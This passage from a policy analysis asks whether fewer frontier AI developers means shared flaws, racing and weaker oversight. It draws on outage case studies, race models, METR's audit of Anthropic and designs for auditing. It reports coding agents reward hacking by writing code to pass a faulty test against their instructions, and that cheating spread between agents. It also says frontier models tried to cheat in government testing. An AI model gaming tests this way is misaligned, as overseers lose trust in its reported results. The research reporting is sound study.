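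That correction works only if firms can use a different method. A law that prescribed one method would prevent it, and compliance costs that kept out new suppliers would weaken it. Still, this research supports a modest worry about slightly worse decisions in normal times, not the critics' prediction of sudden failure everywhere.

### People whom every system rejects

A loss that is small on average can be large for a particular person. Kleinberg and Raghavan raise this as a separate concern. If all employers or lenders use the same algorithm, someone it misjudges may be rejected by all of them. For that person this is a total-failure harm, since acceptance by one employer with a different system could have made up for the other rejections.

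Employers that use different models can still make the same mistake about an applicant if they rely on the same data. Applicants in the pymetrics hiring data that Bommasani and colleagues studied could play the company's games only once every 330 days, so someone who played badly took the same results into every application during that time.

Of the people who applied for four positions, 10 percent failed the screening for all four. The average rejection rate was 41.8 percent, so if the decisions had been independent, roughly 3 percent (0.418⁴) would have failed all four. Of the people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4 percent failed all ten, but this is weaker evidence because that group had only 522 people, about 21 of whom failed every screening, while about 36,000 people applied for four. In the simulation, even the least successful applicant passed 52 of 495 models. Such a person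 could still find work, but might need to search for much longer.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that varied algorithms can leave people out too. If every employer ranks the same candidate second, each behind a different first choice, that candidate gets no job. Neither this argument nor their point about the fixed number of jobs carries over to medicine, which they leave to future work. If a patient's second doctor uses software with the same blind spot as the first doctor's, the patient loses a second opinion and no other patient gains one.

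### The CrowdStrike outage

The number of machines a shared flaw reaches can matter less than who depends on them. In a well-documented case from ordinary software, one flaw hit many organisations at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The update was live for only 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*, but more than eight million machines crashed. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that this was under 1 percent of all Windows devices, but they included computers at airlines and hospitals. Television stations went off the air and hospitals cancelled appointments, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*.

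The outage came partly from a mismatch in the number of input fields the software expected. TechTarget's *Explaining the largest IT outage in history and what's next* describes how CrowdStrike had a program to catch such errors before release, but the program was itself flawed and passed the file. A shared safety test for AI models could fail in the same way.

Machines running Linux or macOS kept working because they did not use the faulty file, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*. This helped only organisations that had such machines and could move essential work to them. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) says that many systems were back within hours, but that it took until 29 July for about 99 percent of the Windows installations to come back online.

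The outage is good evidence that many customers can suffer together when they depend on one product. It provides little evidence about whether rival products fail together, because no other security company's software crashed for the same reason. In the earlier sums, it would count as one developer failing while its customers had no backup ready.

### Three AI services down on one morning

The closest AI case so far came on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok had outages at nearly the same time. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that such outages are common, but it was unusual for all three services to go down together. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives each company's explanation. OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted about 34 minutes, and ChatGPT had a second period of trouble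 later. Anthropic cited an infrastructure problem. SpaceXAI said its Memphis computing centre had failed, and some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours.

No public information confirmed a common cause, but two connections are plausible. SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners", and ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* notes that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. If Anthropic's trouble began there, two competing models failed because they shared a data centre. Some people also suggested that users who could not reach Claude or Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. OpenAI's account of a routing error counts against this, but this kind of overload is a real danger. If three services have equal numbers of users and two go down, the third needs three times its usual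 capacity to serve everyone.

Neither connection involves a flaw in the models themselves. There appears to be no public record of one such flaw causing harm through several developers' systems at once. The closest case comes from testing, where the UK AI Security Institute found that every frontier model it examined tried to cheat, though the models cheated in different ways.

Such a failure would be harder to notice than an outage, because when systems give the same wrong answer, their agreement looks like confirmation. *Scaling Sameness*, from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, applies this point to teams of AI agents. Kleinberg and Raghavan likewise warn that the losses in their model could continue unnoticed at a low level. The lack of a recorded case is therefore only weak evidence that shared flaws do little harm. But critics who predict that one flaw will cause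 failures everywhere cannot yet point to an example among frontier models.

### Failures that spread from one agent to another

The calculations for four developers assumed that failures were either independent or caused by an outside event. A failure can also start in one system and spread to others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with AI agents that wrote code. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The agent could act honestly, by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the test required, which its instructions forbade.

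When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could see what their teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheating submission had been accepted, 94 percent also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest submissions.

By a rough calculation, four agents that each cheated independently 7 percent of the time would all cheat in about 0.002 percent of cases. If any cheat were instead accepted and visible to the other agents, and each of them then copied it 94 percent of the time, all four would cheat in about 21 percent of cases.

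In one experiment, cheating spread among AI agents even though an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the agents who then saw the work, 34 percent cheated as well. The reviewer was the same OpenAI model as the agents, so a model can recognise a cheat in another copy's work and still be prone to cheat itself. Its ability to recognise cheats is somewhat reassuring for anyone who has to use one developer's model to check itself.

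Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for the rest. But when the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

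The first 14 experiments, with about 16,000 of the 20,111 agents, all used one OpenAI model, so they mainly show how a fault spreads among copies of a single model, as in a large team of agents that a company builds from one supplier. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates may be quite different in ordinary work.

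Smaller experiments with other models suggest that using a different supplier can help. The other OpenAI models and two open-weight models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This does not prove that Anthropic's models are generally more resistant, because Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

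A team with one resistant member would avoid total failure in the strict sense, but its other members might still cheat. Whether they did could depend on when they were warned. When an honest agent warned the team's chat about a cheat that was not marked as accepted in the record, 20 percent of the others cheated, compared with 82 percent when the same warning came after the cheat had been marked as accepted.

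## What does oversight gain and lose when there are few developers?

A flaw that several developers share does less harm if someone finds it early. With a fixed number of staff, supervisors can give each firm three times as much attention if there are four firms instead of twelve. Four firms can also reach an agreement more easily, and they have fewer buildings and networks for a thief to break into. But supervisors may come to depend on these few firms for information, and governments may hesitate to punish them.

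### Examining one company in depth

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic from inside the company between 12 August and 29 October 2026. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the data covered unreleased models, although METR did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

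METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

METR's work took about 27 person-weeks, or half a year of one person's time. Examining the 12 developers that ITIF counts above the EU's higher threshold in the same way would take about six people for a year, and examining four would take two people. A full inspection would take more work, because METR studied only one question. But even at ten times the effort, inspecting 12 developers instead of four would require only about 40 more staff. Needing fewer inspectors is therefore a weak reason to want a small field, unless qualified people are so scarce that no supervisor can hire them.

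METR's access revealed information that the public could not see. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same document, where it called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

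### What Anthropic kept private

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's publications. METR could disclose these redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other AI developers move faster.

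Outsiders therefore cannot fully check the estimate, which depends on how one analyses the test scores. Different analyses give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, that figure may be lower because earlier scores understated the abilities of Anthropic's models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

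Anthropic had commercial reasons for the redactions, and these would remain if there were fewer developers. If only three were left, each would still want to learn the others' methods. Even the only domestic developer would still have foreign rivals to hide its methods from.

METR also depends on developers for access. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR in. METR takes no payment, although developers give it free use of their models. Despite this dependence, METR (2026) wrote in May 2026 that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

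A small field also lets one evaluator compare all the main developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which the companies made hardly any redactions that mattered to the conclusions. But an evaluator that overlooks a problem at one developer may overlook it at all four. Using several evaluators for each developer would reduce that risk. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators that the company works with, SecureBio and Accenture.

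### Why more developers might race harder

Developers have more reason to cut corners on safety if a rival may overtake them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or surpass people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

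If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though each expects to lose from AGI.

A simple example shows why they don't stop. Suppose the winner gains 100, and a catastrophe costs every firm 200, whether or not it took part. With two equal firms and a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, each can expect

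$$0.9 \times \frac{100}{2} - 0.1 \times 200 = 25$$

With five firms and a 20 percent risk, each can expect

$$0.8 \times \frac{100}{5} - 0.2 \times 200 = -24$$

All five firms would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one firm leaves the race and the other four continue with a 19 percent risk, the firm that left has an expected payoff of −38, which is worse than if it had stayed.

The critical number also determines whether giving each firm more resources makes AGI safer. More resources always bring AGI sooner, and they make it more dangerous unless the number of firms is below the critical number, in which case firms also spend enough more on safety to make it safer. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Dziuda as favouring policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. By the same reasoning, compliance costs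 in a small field could increase the danger if they used up money that firms would have spent on safety. The costs would do less harm, or none, if the required work itself made the models safer.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

These results assume that being first is enormously valuable. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much that matters in a related model. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and a catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all. A developer will accept another month's delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard (the accumulated risk of catastrophe) by at least

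$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here *N* is the number of developers and *r* is the monthly discount rate, which measures their impatience. *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term grows with *N* because each developer counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second also grows with *N* because each developer has more rivals to take the prize from.

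| Gan's scenarios | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Four developers racing | 10.6% | 95% | 81% |
| Three developers, no reward for being first | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Three developers under one common limit | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

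Removing the reward for being first lowers the risk far more than removing one developer does. The reward may be smaller than in the race models, since followers have stayed within a year of the leaders and the leader often changes.

The 75 percent risk in the table is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also tries 25 percent, which narrows the gap between racing and a common limit from 69 percentage points to 21. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. At those levels, no value of *κ* would make three developers spend half their computing power on capability, the share the scenario requires. The table is therefore better evidence about what drives a race than about how dangerous a race would be.

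Another assumption is that a catastrophe hurts every firm, no matter which one causes it. If it hurt only the firm responsible, any firm could avoid the loss by leaving the race, and none would race at an expected loss. Legal liability could shift more of the loss to the responsible firm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also finds that firms may race at an expected loss, and argues that well-designed liability can deter them. But a company cannot pay more than it is worth, so liability deters less as the possible damage grows.

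The Chicago model also holds the industry's total resources constant, although a new developer may bring its own, as it does in Gan's model. If each newcomer also adds its own danger, developers beyond the third may each race less hard, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, up to five developers.

An earlier model gives the opposite result. Polborn (2025), who also co-wrote the Chicago paper, studied rivals whose competition for a prize puts everyone at risk. In that model, the danger arises when there are at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. Going from five developers to three would therefore increase the danger, and only a monopoly would remove it.

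Even if the Chicago model is right, compliance costs may do little to slow the race to AGI, because they are most likely to drive out firms that have little chance of getting there first.

### Agreements, and the law against them

Four developers form six pairs, and twelve form 66, so a small group has fewer relationships in which someone must watch for cheating. A small group may also respond better when one member slows down. In Gan's model, if one developer slows down slightly, its rivals do the same when

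$$\frac{\Pi}{B} > N(N-2)$$

where *Π* is the prize for winning and *B* is what each developer's business is worth without it. With two developers the right side is zero, so the other one always slows down too. With three, the prize must be more than three times *B*, and with five, more than fifteen times. If the prize is smaller than that, the rivals speed up.

Voluntary restraint still reduces risk much less than a rule that binds everyone. When one of Gan's three developers cuts its capability research to the level of the common limit, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common limit achieves. A joint promise would not hold, because each developer would gain by breaking it. The White House accord includes no such promise and lets each company set its own pace.

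In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down, while METR was examining Anthropic's own acceleration. Someone caught in a race like Gan's could sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first. A company that wanted only to look responsible could behave the same way.

If Amodei's rivals agreed to slow down together, they might break American antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually treat an agreement to fix prices or limit output as illegal in itself. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A shared method for testing models would probably fall under the rule of reason, but a promise to delay better models looks more like a limit on output.

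Chatbot subscribers brought such a case against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

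The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. Competitors may lawfully reach the same view separately, and even copy one another. But the fewer competitors there are, the more easily they can coordinate without communicating, and the harder it is for a court to tell whether they had an agreement. Fear of such suits could also discourage developers from sharing safety information, even where the law allows it.

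Gan notes that the Department of Justice applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting. He would treat limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. Executives who meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices, and a small group can more easily keep an agreement on either. A law that set the same limit for every developer would avoid much of this problem, because developers would be obeying the government rather than bargaining with each other.

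### The extreme case of a single project

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, considers the extreme case of concentration, in which all Western developers merge. The merger would end the race between them, although teams inside the project might still compete. It would also end what Forethought calls races to the top, in which companies examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products for customers who can tell the difference.

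Merging Western AI projects would have an uncertain effect on competition with China. Pooling their computing power could give the West a longer lead, which it could use to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a large bureaucracy might waste the lead. A government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would also find it harder to pause.

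Security is another uncertain gain. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and probably more money and government help to protect them. But thieves would have more reason to attack it, and perhaps to attack sooner. Larger projects also tend to need more employees and buildings, so a large enough one could offer more ways in than several smaller ones. Governments could also help or require several companies to protect their models. Forethought expects a merger to protect models better against small groups than against China, which has the skill to break into well-defended systems and would want the single project's models even more.

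Forethought's main concern about merging AI developers into a single project is concentrated power. The project would have no Western rival with the expertise to expose wrongdoing and no commercial reason to sell its best models to anyone else. Its leaders could more easily give AI systems secret loyalties, and those systems might help a small group seize control of the government. Lawmakers could require the project to share its models and submit to outside checks. Forethought answers that a powerful project could abandon such a policy, whereas a company shares its products because it would otherwise lose customers to competitors. Forethought's best guess, held with little confidence, is that a merger would do more harm than good. It would reconsider if several companies could not secure their models or if regulation failed to restrain the race between them.

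Forethought's argument is weaker if the field shrinks only from five developers to three, because three companies could still expose one another's misconduct and compete for customers. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* argues that mergers between competing AI developers would make it easier to slow AI development, but that mergers between developers and their suppliers would make it harder. If separate companies make the chips, collect the data and train the models, any one of them can obstruct a project that it considers dangerous. Some of today's concentration combines developers with suppliers, since Google and Microsoft both build models and own the cloud computers that other developers rent.

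### Regulators who depend on the firms they regulate

Supervisors may rely on large developers for expertise as well as information. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes an August 2026 study by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón. They argue that the EU's rules make large technology companies "co-stewards" of AI governance, because the companies help decide in practice how to assess risk and supply much of the computing infrastructure. Companies that signed the Code of Practice sit on a task force that helps the AI Office apply the code consistently.

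The European Commission replies that independent experts wrote the code, in a process with nearly 1,000 participants, including academics and civil society groups. The AI Office also chairs the task force. Wide consultation makes it harder for one company to dictate the text, but it does not give officials their own way to check what a developer tells them.

*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models what can happen without such means. A supplier decides how open to make its system to inspection and how much harm to prevent. Its customers then decide how closely to monitor it, and regulators can punish only what someone can prove. The supplier meets only the minimum requirement for openness. Customers who cannot easily switch gain little from finding a fault, so they monitor less, and the supplier then spends less on preventing harm.

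In their worked example, the chance of harm is 60 percent if the supplier does nothing. These are the results under three sets of conditions:

| Conditions | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Switching is costly, no independent audits | 37% |
| Switching is cheap, no independent audits | 27% |
| Switching is cheap, strong independent audits | 0% |

The numbers are illustrative, but Burnat and Davidson also prove that strong enough audit rights work no matter how hard it is for customers to switch developers. This matters in a small field, where dissatisfied customers have few alternatives. A regulator could compensate by obtaining evidence that the developer does not control. METR had no right to such evidence, because Anthropic chose to admit METR and decided what METR could publish.

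Auditors, too, can become dependent on the developers they audit. If one client leaves, a commercial auditor with four equal clients loses a quarter of its income, while one with fifty equal clients loses only 2 percent. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. With so few developers to audit, a firm that only audits AI developers would struggle to avoid financial dependence.

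### Lobbying, and companies too important to punish

Large firms sometimes admit that they can comply with regulation more easily than small ones. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2018 that a company of Facebook's size had the resources to follow more rules, while a smaller one might struggle. Firms also find it easier to pay for lobbying when there are few of them. If a favourable rule is worth €100 million to an industry of four equal firms, each gains €25 million and might spend €5 million on lobbying by itself. If the industry has a hundred equal firms, each gains only €1 million, so none would spend €5 million alone.

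But support for regulation does not prove that a firm wants to harm smaller rivals. As Bueno de Mesquita points out in the university's summary, a common rule can relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with competitors. The design of a rule offers a clue to its supporters' motives. An audit requirement only for companies with more than $500 million in revenue gives a large developer no cost advantage over a startup below that limit, though it may give one over a medium-sized rival. Large companies also disagree with each other, as they did over the audit requirement in Illinois.

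A government may also hesitate to punish a company that many people need. The European Commission can now restrict a model's access to the market. If three developers have equal shares, banning one model could leave a third of customers needing a replacement, and the other two developers might not have enough computers to serve them. With ten equal developers, only a tenth of customers would have to move. When there are few developers, they may therefore doubt that regulators would ever use their strongest power.

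Fines are a more credible threat than a ban because the service keeps running, but they deter only if they exceed what the company gains by breaking the rule. How hard it is to ban the largest developer depends less on how many other developers there are than on how many customers depend on it. If one developer served most hospitals, regulators would find it as hard to ban if it were one of twelve as if it were one of three.

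### Who else can check the results?

Academic researchers produced many of the advances behind today's models, but universities now have almost no access to the most advanced systems, as Konwinski notes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He sees safety as a process of correcting errors and fears that private companies will decide who may look for them. He cites, for example, an Anthropic policy that let the company's product secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be using it to train competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected.

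METR's work is a partial answer. A few people with internal data can learn things about a developer that even many outsiders could not. But they choose their own questions and use the methods they know, and other scientists cannot repeat their analysis if the evidence is secret. Outsiders can examine open-weight models, the best of which are only months behind the frontier, but they could still miss a fault that first appears in the most capable models.

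Having more developers would not by itself solve this problem, since fifty secretive companies could shut researchers out as effectively as five. Konwinski proposes a publicly and privately funded "research commons" with enough computing power to work at the frontier. He concedes that it would have less money than the largest companies, but hopes that a smaller budget would lead its researchers to methods those companies overlook.

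Greater openness might also slow the race without removing any developer. In Gan's model, if every developer immediately published its discoveries about capability, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by their common limit. In practice, companies publish late and keep some research to themselves. Foreign rivals can read whatever they do publish, as can anyone who wants to use the discoveries to cause harm.

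## Can strict rules be written so that they do not produce sameness?

A strict safety rule can spare small developers its costs if it covers only large ones. It can also leave developers free to build different systems if it accepts different ways of proving compliance. Several systems may still fail together, so supervisors also need to look for flaws that different companies' systems share.

### Where to draw the line

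Lawmakers would like thresholds to track danger, but *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that they have to settle for something they can measure. Any such threshold gives companies near it a reason to stay below. If a company keeps 10 percent of its revenue as profit, and passing $500 million in revenue adds $5 million a year in compliance costs, it earns $50 million at the threshold. At $520 million in revenue, it earns $52 million before compliance costs but only $47 million after them, so growth leaves it worse off until revenue passes $550 million. If lawmakers phased the duties in evenly between $500 million and $1 billion, each extra dollar of revenue would bring ten cents of profit and about one cent of compliance cost, so the company would have no reason to hold back. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that some observers expect companies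 to avoid crossing both the compute and revenue thresholds in California's law.

A compute threshold is the easier of the two to avoid. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to build a highly capable model without crossing one. A developer can fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models, enlarge an existing model, or let the model do more computation when it answers a question. None of the thresholds the paper examined counts this last kind of computation. Compute thresholds also become outdated. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains, better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability, so dangerous models can fall below a fixed threshold. Cheaper chips also bring more ordinary companies above it.

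In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies instead of models. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that a high enough spending threshold would spare startups and reduce the pressure towards concentration. Regulators would also no longer have to decide whether a failed training run counts towards a model's total, or when an updated model becomes a new one. The rules could also cover dangers that can't be detected from a model's properties, such as an employee sabotaging security systems.

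A spending trigger also helps variety because it does not favour any particular way of building AI. A compute threshold, by contrast, makes large training runs more expensive than other methods. That could encourage new approaches, but if many developers avoided the threshold by adapting the same open-weight model, their products would inherit the same errors.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a company could not easily escape a spending trigger by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already treat firms under common control as one, and such tricks would be obvious among the five to ten American companies at the frontier. They take more seriously the objection that small developers may one day build models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and they admit that they have no very good answer to it. An exemption for small firms therefore protects variety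 but leaves uncovered some harms that a single failure could cause. Lawmakers could cover more of these harms by keeping one narrow duty for every developer, such as a test for biological weapons knowledge, and reserving the rest for large companies.

### Free tools that everyone uses

Governments can also lower the fixed cost of compliance by paying part of it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) suggests open-source compliance tools, grants for academic and non-profit developers, and sandboxes in which startups can experiment under supervision. Relative to their budgets, small developers benefit most from free tools. But if the tools include a free set of tests, developers would probably all train their systems to pass those same tests.

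Public tests already overlap a great deal. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and found that all five used the same general-knowledge test, MMLU. It then used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the risks named in the EU's Code of Practice. On average, 61.6 percent of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2 percent unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research alone.

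Prandi and colleagues chose the six benchmarks, and most of these test general knowledge or reasoning, so the gap in developers' own safety testing is probably smaller. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) reports that companies often build internal tests but rarely share them or let outsiders examine them. These tests may vary widely, but outsiders can't tell how much.

A government that wants to cut costs without spreading one method could fund several competing sets of tests, or something more neutral, such as computing time. California's law moves toward the second option by setting up a consortium, CalCompute, to explore public computing facilities for AI research.

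### Setting the goal and leaving the method open

Lawmakers can state the result they want and let developers work out how to achieve it. A rule might say that a model must not give an untrained person meaningful help in making a biological weapon. Developers could meet it by filtering training data, training the model to refuse such requests, or monitoring users. An attacker who defeated one of these safeguards would not automatically defeat the others.

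Under outcome rules, regulators still have to decide whether each developer has met the goal. If every regulator uses the same test, developers will build their systems to pass it and lose much of their freedom to differ. Outcome rules therefore protect variety only if regulators accept different kinds of evidence, which makes their decisions slower and harder to predict.

A simulation gives some idea of how firms might respond to more precise rules. He (2026), in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules*, modelled markets of 80 firms that choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to openly breaking it. The firms learn which strategies pay and copy successful rivals. He compared several kinds of rule, of which these are four:

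| Rule | Firms just inside the legal limit | Harm to consumers (index) |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Precise and fixed | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Precise and regularly updated | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Precise and updated, with randomised audits and a check on actual harm | 38.0% | 0.177 |

The precise rule led more firms to operate at the edge of what was legal and increased harm. Most of the improvement in the last row came from checking actual harm. In a smaller set of runs, removing that check raised harm from 0.177 to 0.197, while removing the randomised audits raised it only to 0.179. The vague rule did about as well as the most elaborate design.

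The simulation uses assumed costs and payoffs for firms rather than estimates from a real industry, and it does not measure whether firms make the same mistakes. The check on harm also works best for frequent, visible problems such as false medical advice. With a rare catastrophe, a regulator cannot wait for the outcome and has to rely on tests beforehand.

### Several auditors

If regulators must rely on tests, they can at least have different people carry them out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for a large and varied pool of auditors, partly to avoid a single point of failure.

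The benefit depends on whether auditors share what they find. Suppose four developers' models have the same hidden flaw, each auditor's method has an independent 70 percent chance of exposing it, and developers fix every flaw they learn about.

| Arrangement | Flaw remains in at least one model | Flaw remains in all four |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor examines all four | 30% | 30% |
| Each developer has its own auditor | 76% | 0.8% |
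| Each has its own auditor, and auditors share findings | 0.8% | 0.8% |

Using separate auditors who keep their findings secret nearly eliminates the chance that the flaw survives in every model, but makes it more likely to survive in at least one. If one faulty model is enough to cause harm, this is worse than having a single auditor. Sharing findings solves the problem if the auditors have different blind spots. But many auditors will come from the same few companies and use the same software, so the true figures would be less favourable. Developers would also have to let auditors share information that is now confidential.

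Rules to keep auditors independent could reduce variety. Brundage and colleagues note that in other industries, an auditor's independence is questioned when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees. Under a 10 percent limit, an auditor serving only frontier developers, each paying equal fees, would need ten clients, and Ball and Ramakrishnan count ten such developers in the United States. The limit would then favour having one or two auditors examine every frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or auditors who also serve other kinds of company.

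Letting auditors choose their own methods makes their results harder to compare. If two auditors give two developers a clean report after different examinations, a hospital choosing between the developers cannot tell which report to trust more. Brundage and colleagues would standardise the process and the statement of confidence but leave the methods to the auditors. They define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. They also warn that rigid standards lead to box-ticking and that loose ones let companies shop for a lenient auditor.

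### Tests that change

A developer cannot train for a test if it does not know what the test contains. Suppose there are ten known kinds of attack on a model, and a regulator always tests the same three. A developer can pass by defending against only those three. If the regulator draws three at random each time, the same developer has a 1 in 120 chance of passing. Even a developer that defends against nine of the ten passes only 70 percent of the time.

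The main objection is that a careful developer would fail three times in ten, while a careless one might pass through luck. Investors could not predict when a model would reach the market, and customers could not compare two developers who had faced different attacks. A regulator could reduce both problems by giving every model a common set of questions for comparison and a changing set to discourage narrow preparation. More draws would also reduce the role of luck, but they would cost more.

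*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends keeping tests secure and up to date so that developers cannot game them. Brundage and colleagues add that companies should promise not to keep test questions or train on them without permission. Auditors can plant distinctive data among the questions and later check whether a model has learned it. But secrecy does not always prevent sameness. American banks grew more alike while the Fed's stress-test model was secret, because they could tell from their results which loans to avoid. AI developers could learn from their test results in the same way.

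### Looking for flaws that developers share

Auditing companies one at a time can miss a danger that appears only when someone compares them. Bank regulators distinguish between microprudential rules, which strengthen each bank, and macroprudential rules, which address risks that banks share. Mehta's two-layer proposal would apply macroprudential rules to AI systems that developers use internally.

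In the first layer, company testers and outside researchers report dangerous findings to a government coordinator, who sends them to expert groups with response plans ready. The coordinator also looks for coincidences that could be warning signs, such as the same type of jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards) working at two companies within a short period. The coordinator would also track what the companies have in common, including training data, cloud providers, test suites, software tools and staff who move between them.

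The second layer sets how much protection each model needs. One of its three measures is "effective compute-at-risk":

$$\text{ECAR} = C \times A \times R$$

Here *C* is the model's effective training computation, *A* is how independently it can act, and *R* is how many systems and people it can affect. *A* and *R* are both scaled from 0 to 1 relative to the highest in the industry. A second measure counts hours of expert testing, weighted by the testers' skill, independence and access. Under the paper's illustrative weights, an hour with full access to the model counts five times as much as an hour with only the ordinary interface. A third measure is how consistently the model behaves safely under attack. Models that score badly would need more isolation, more audits or a slower release. Requirements would tighten when the whole industry was advancing quickly, and the largest developers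 would face the strictest ones.
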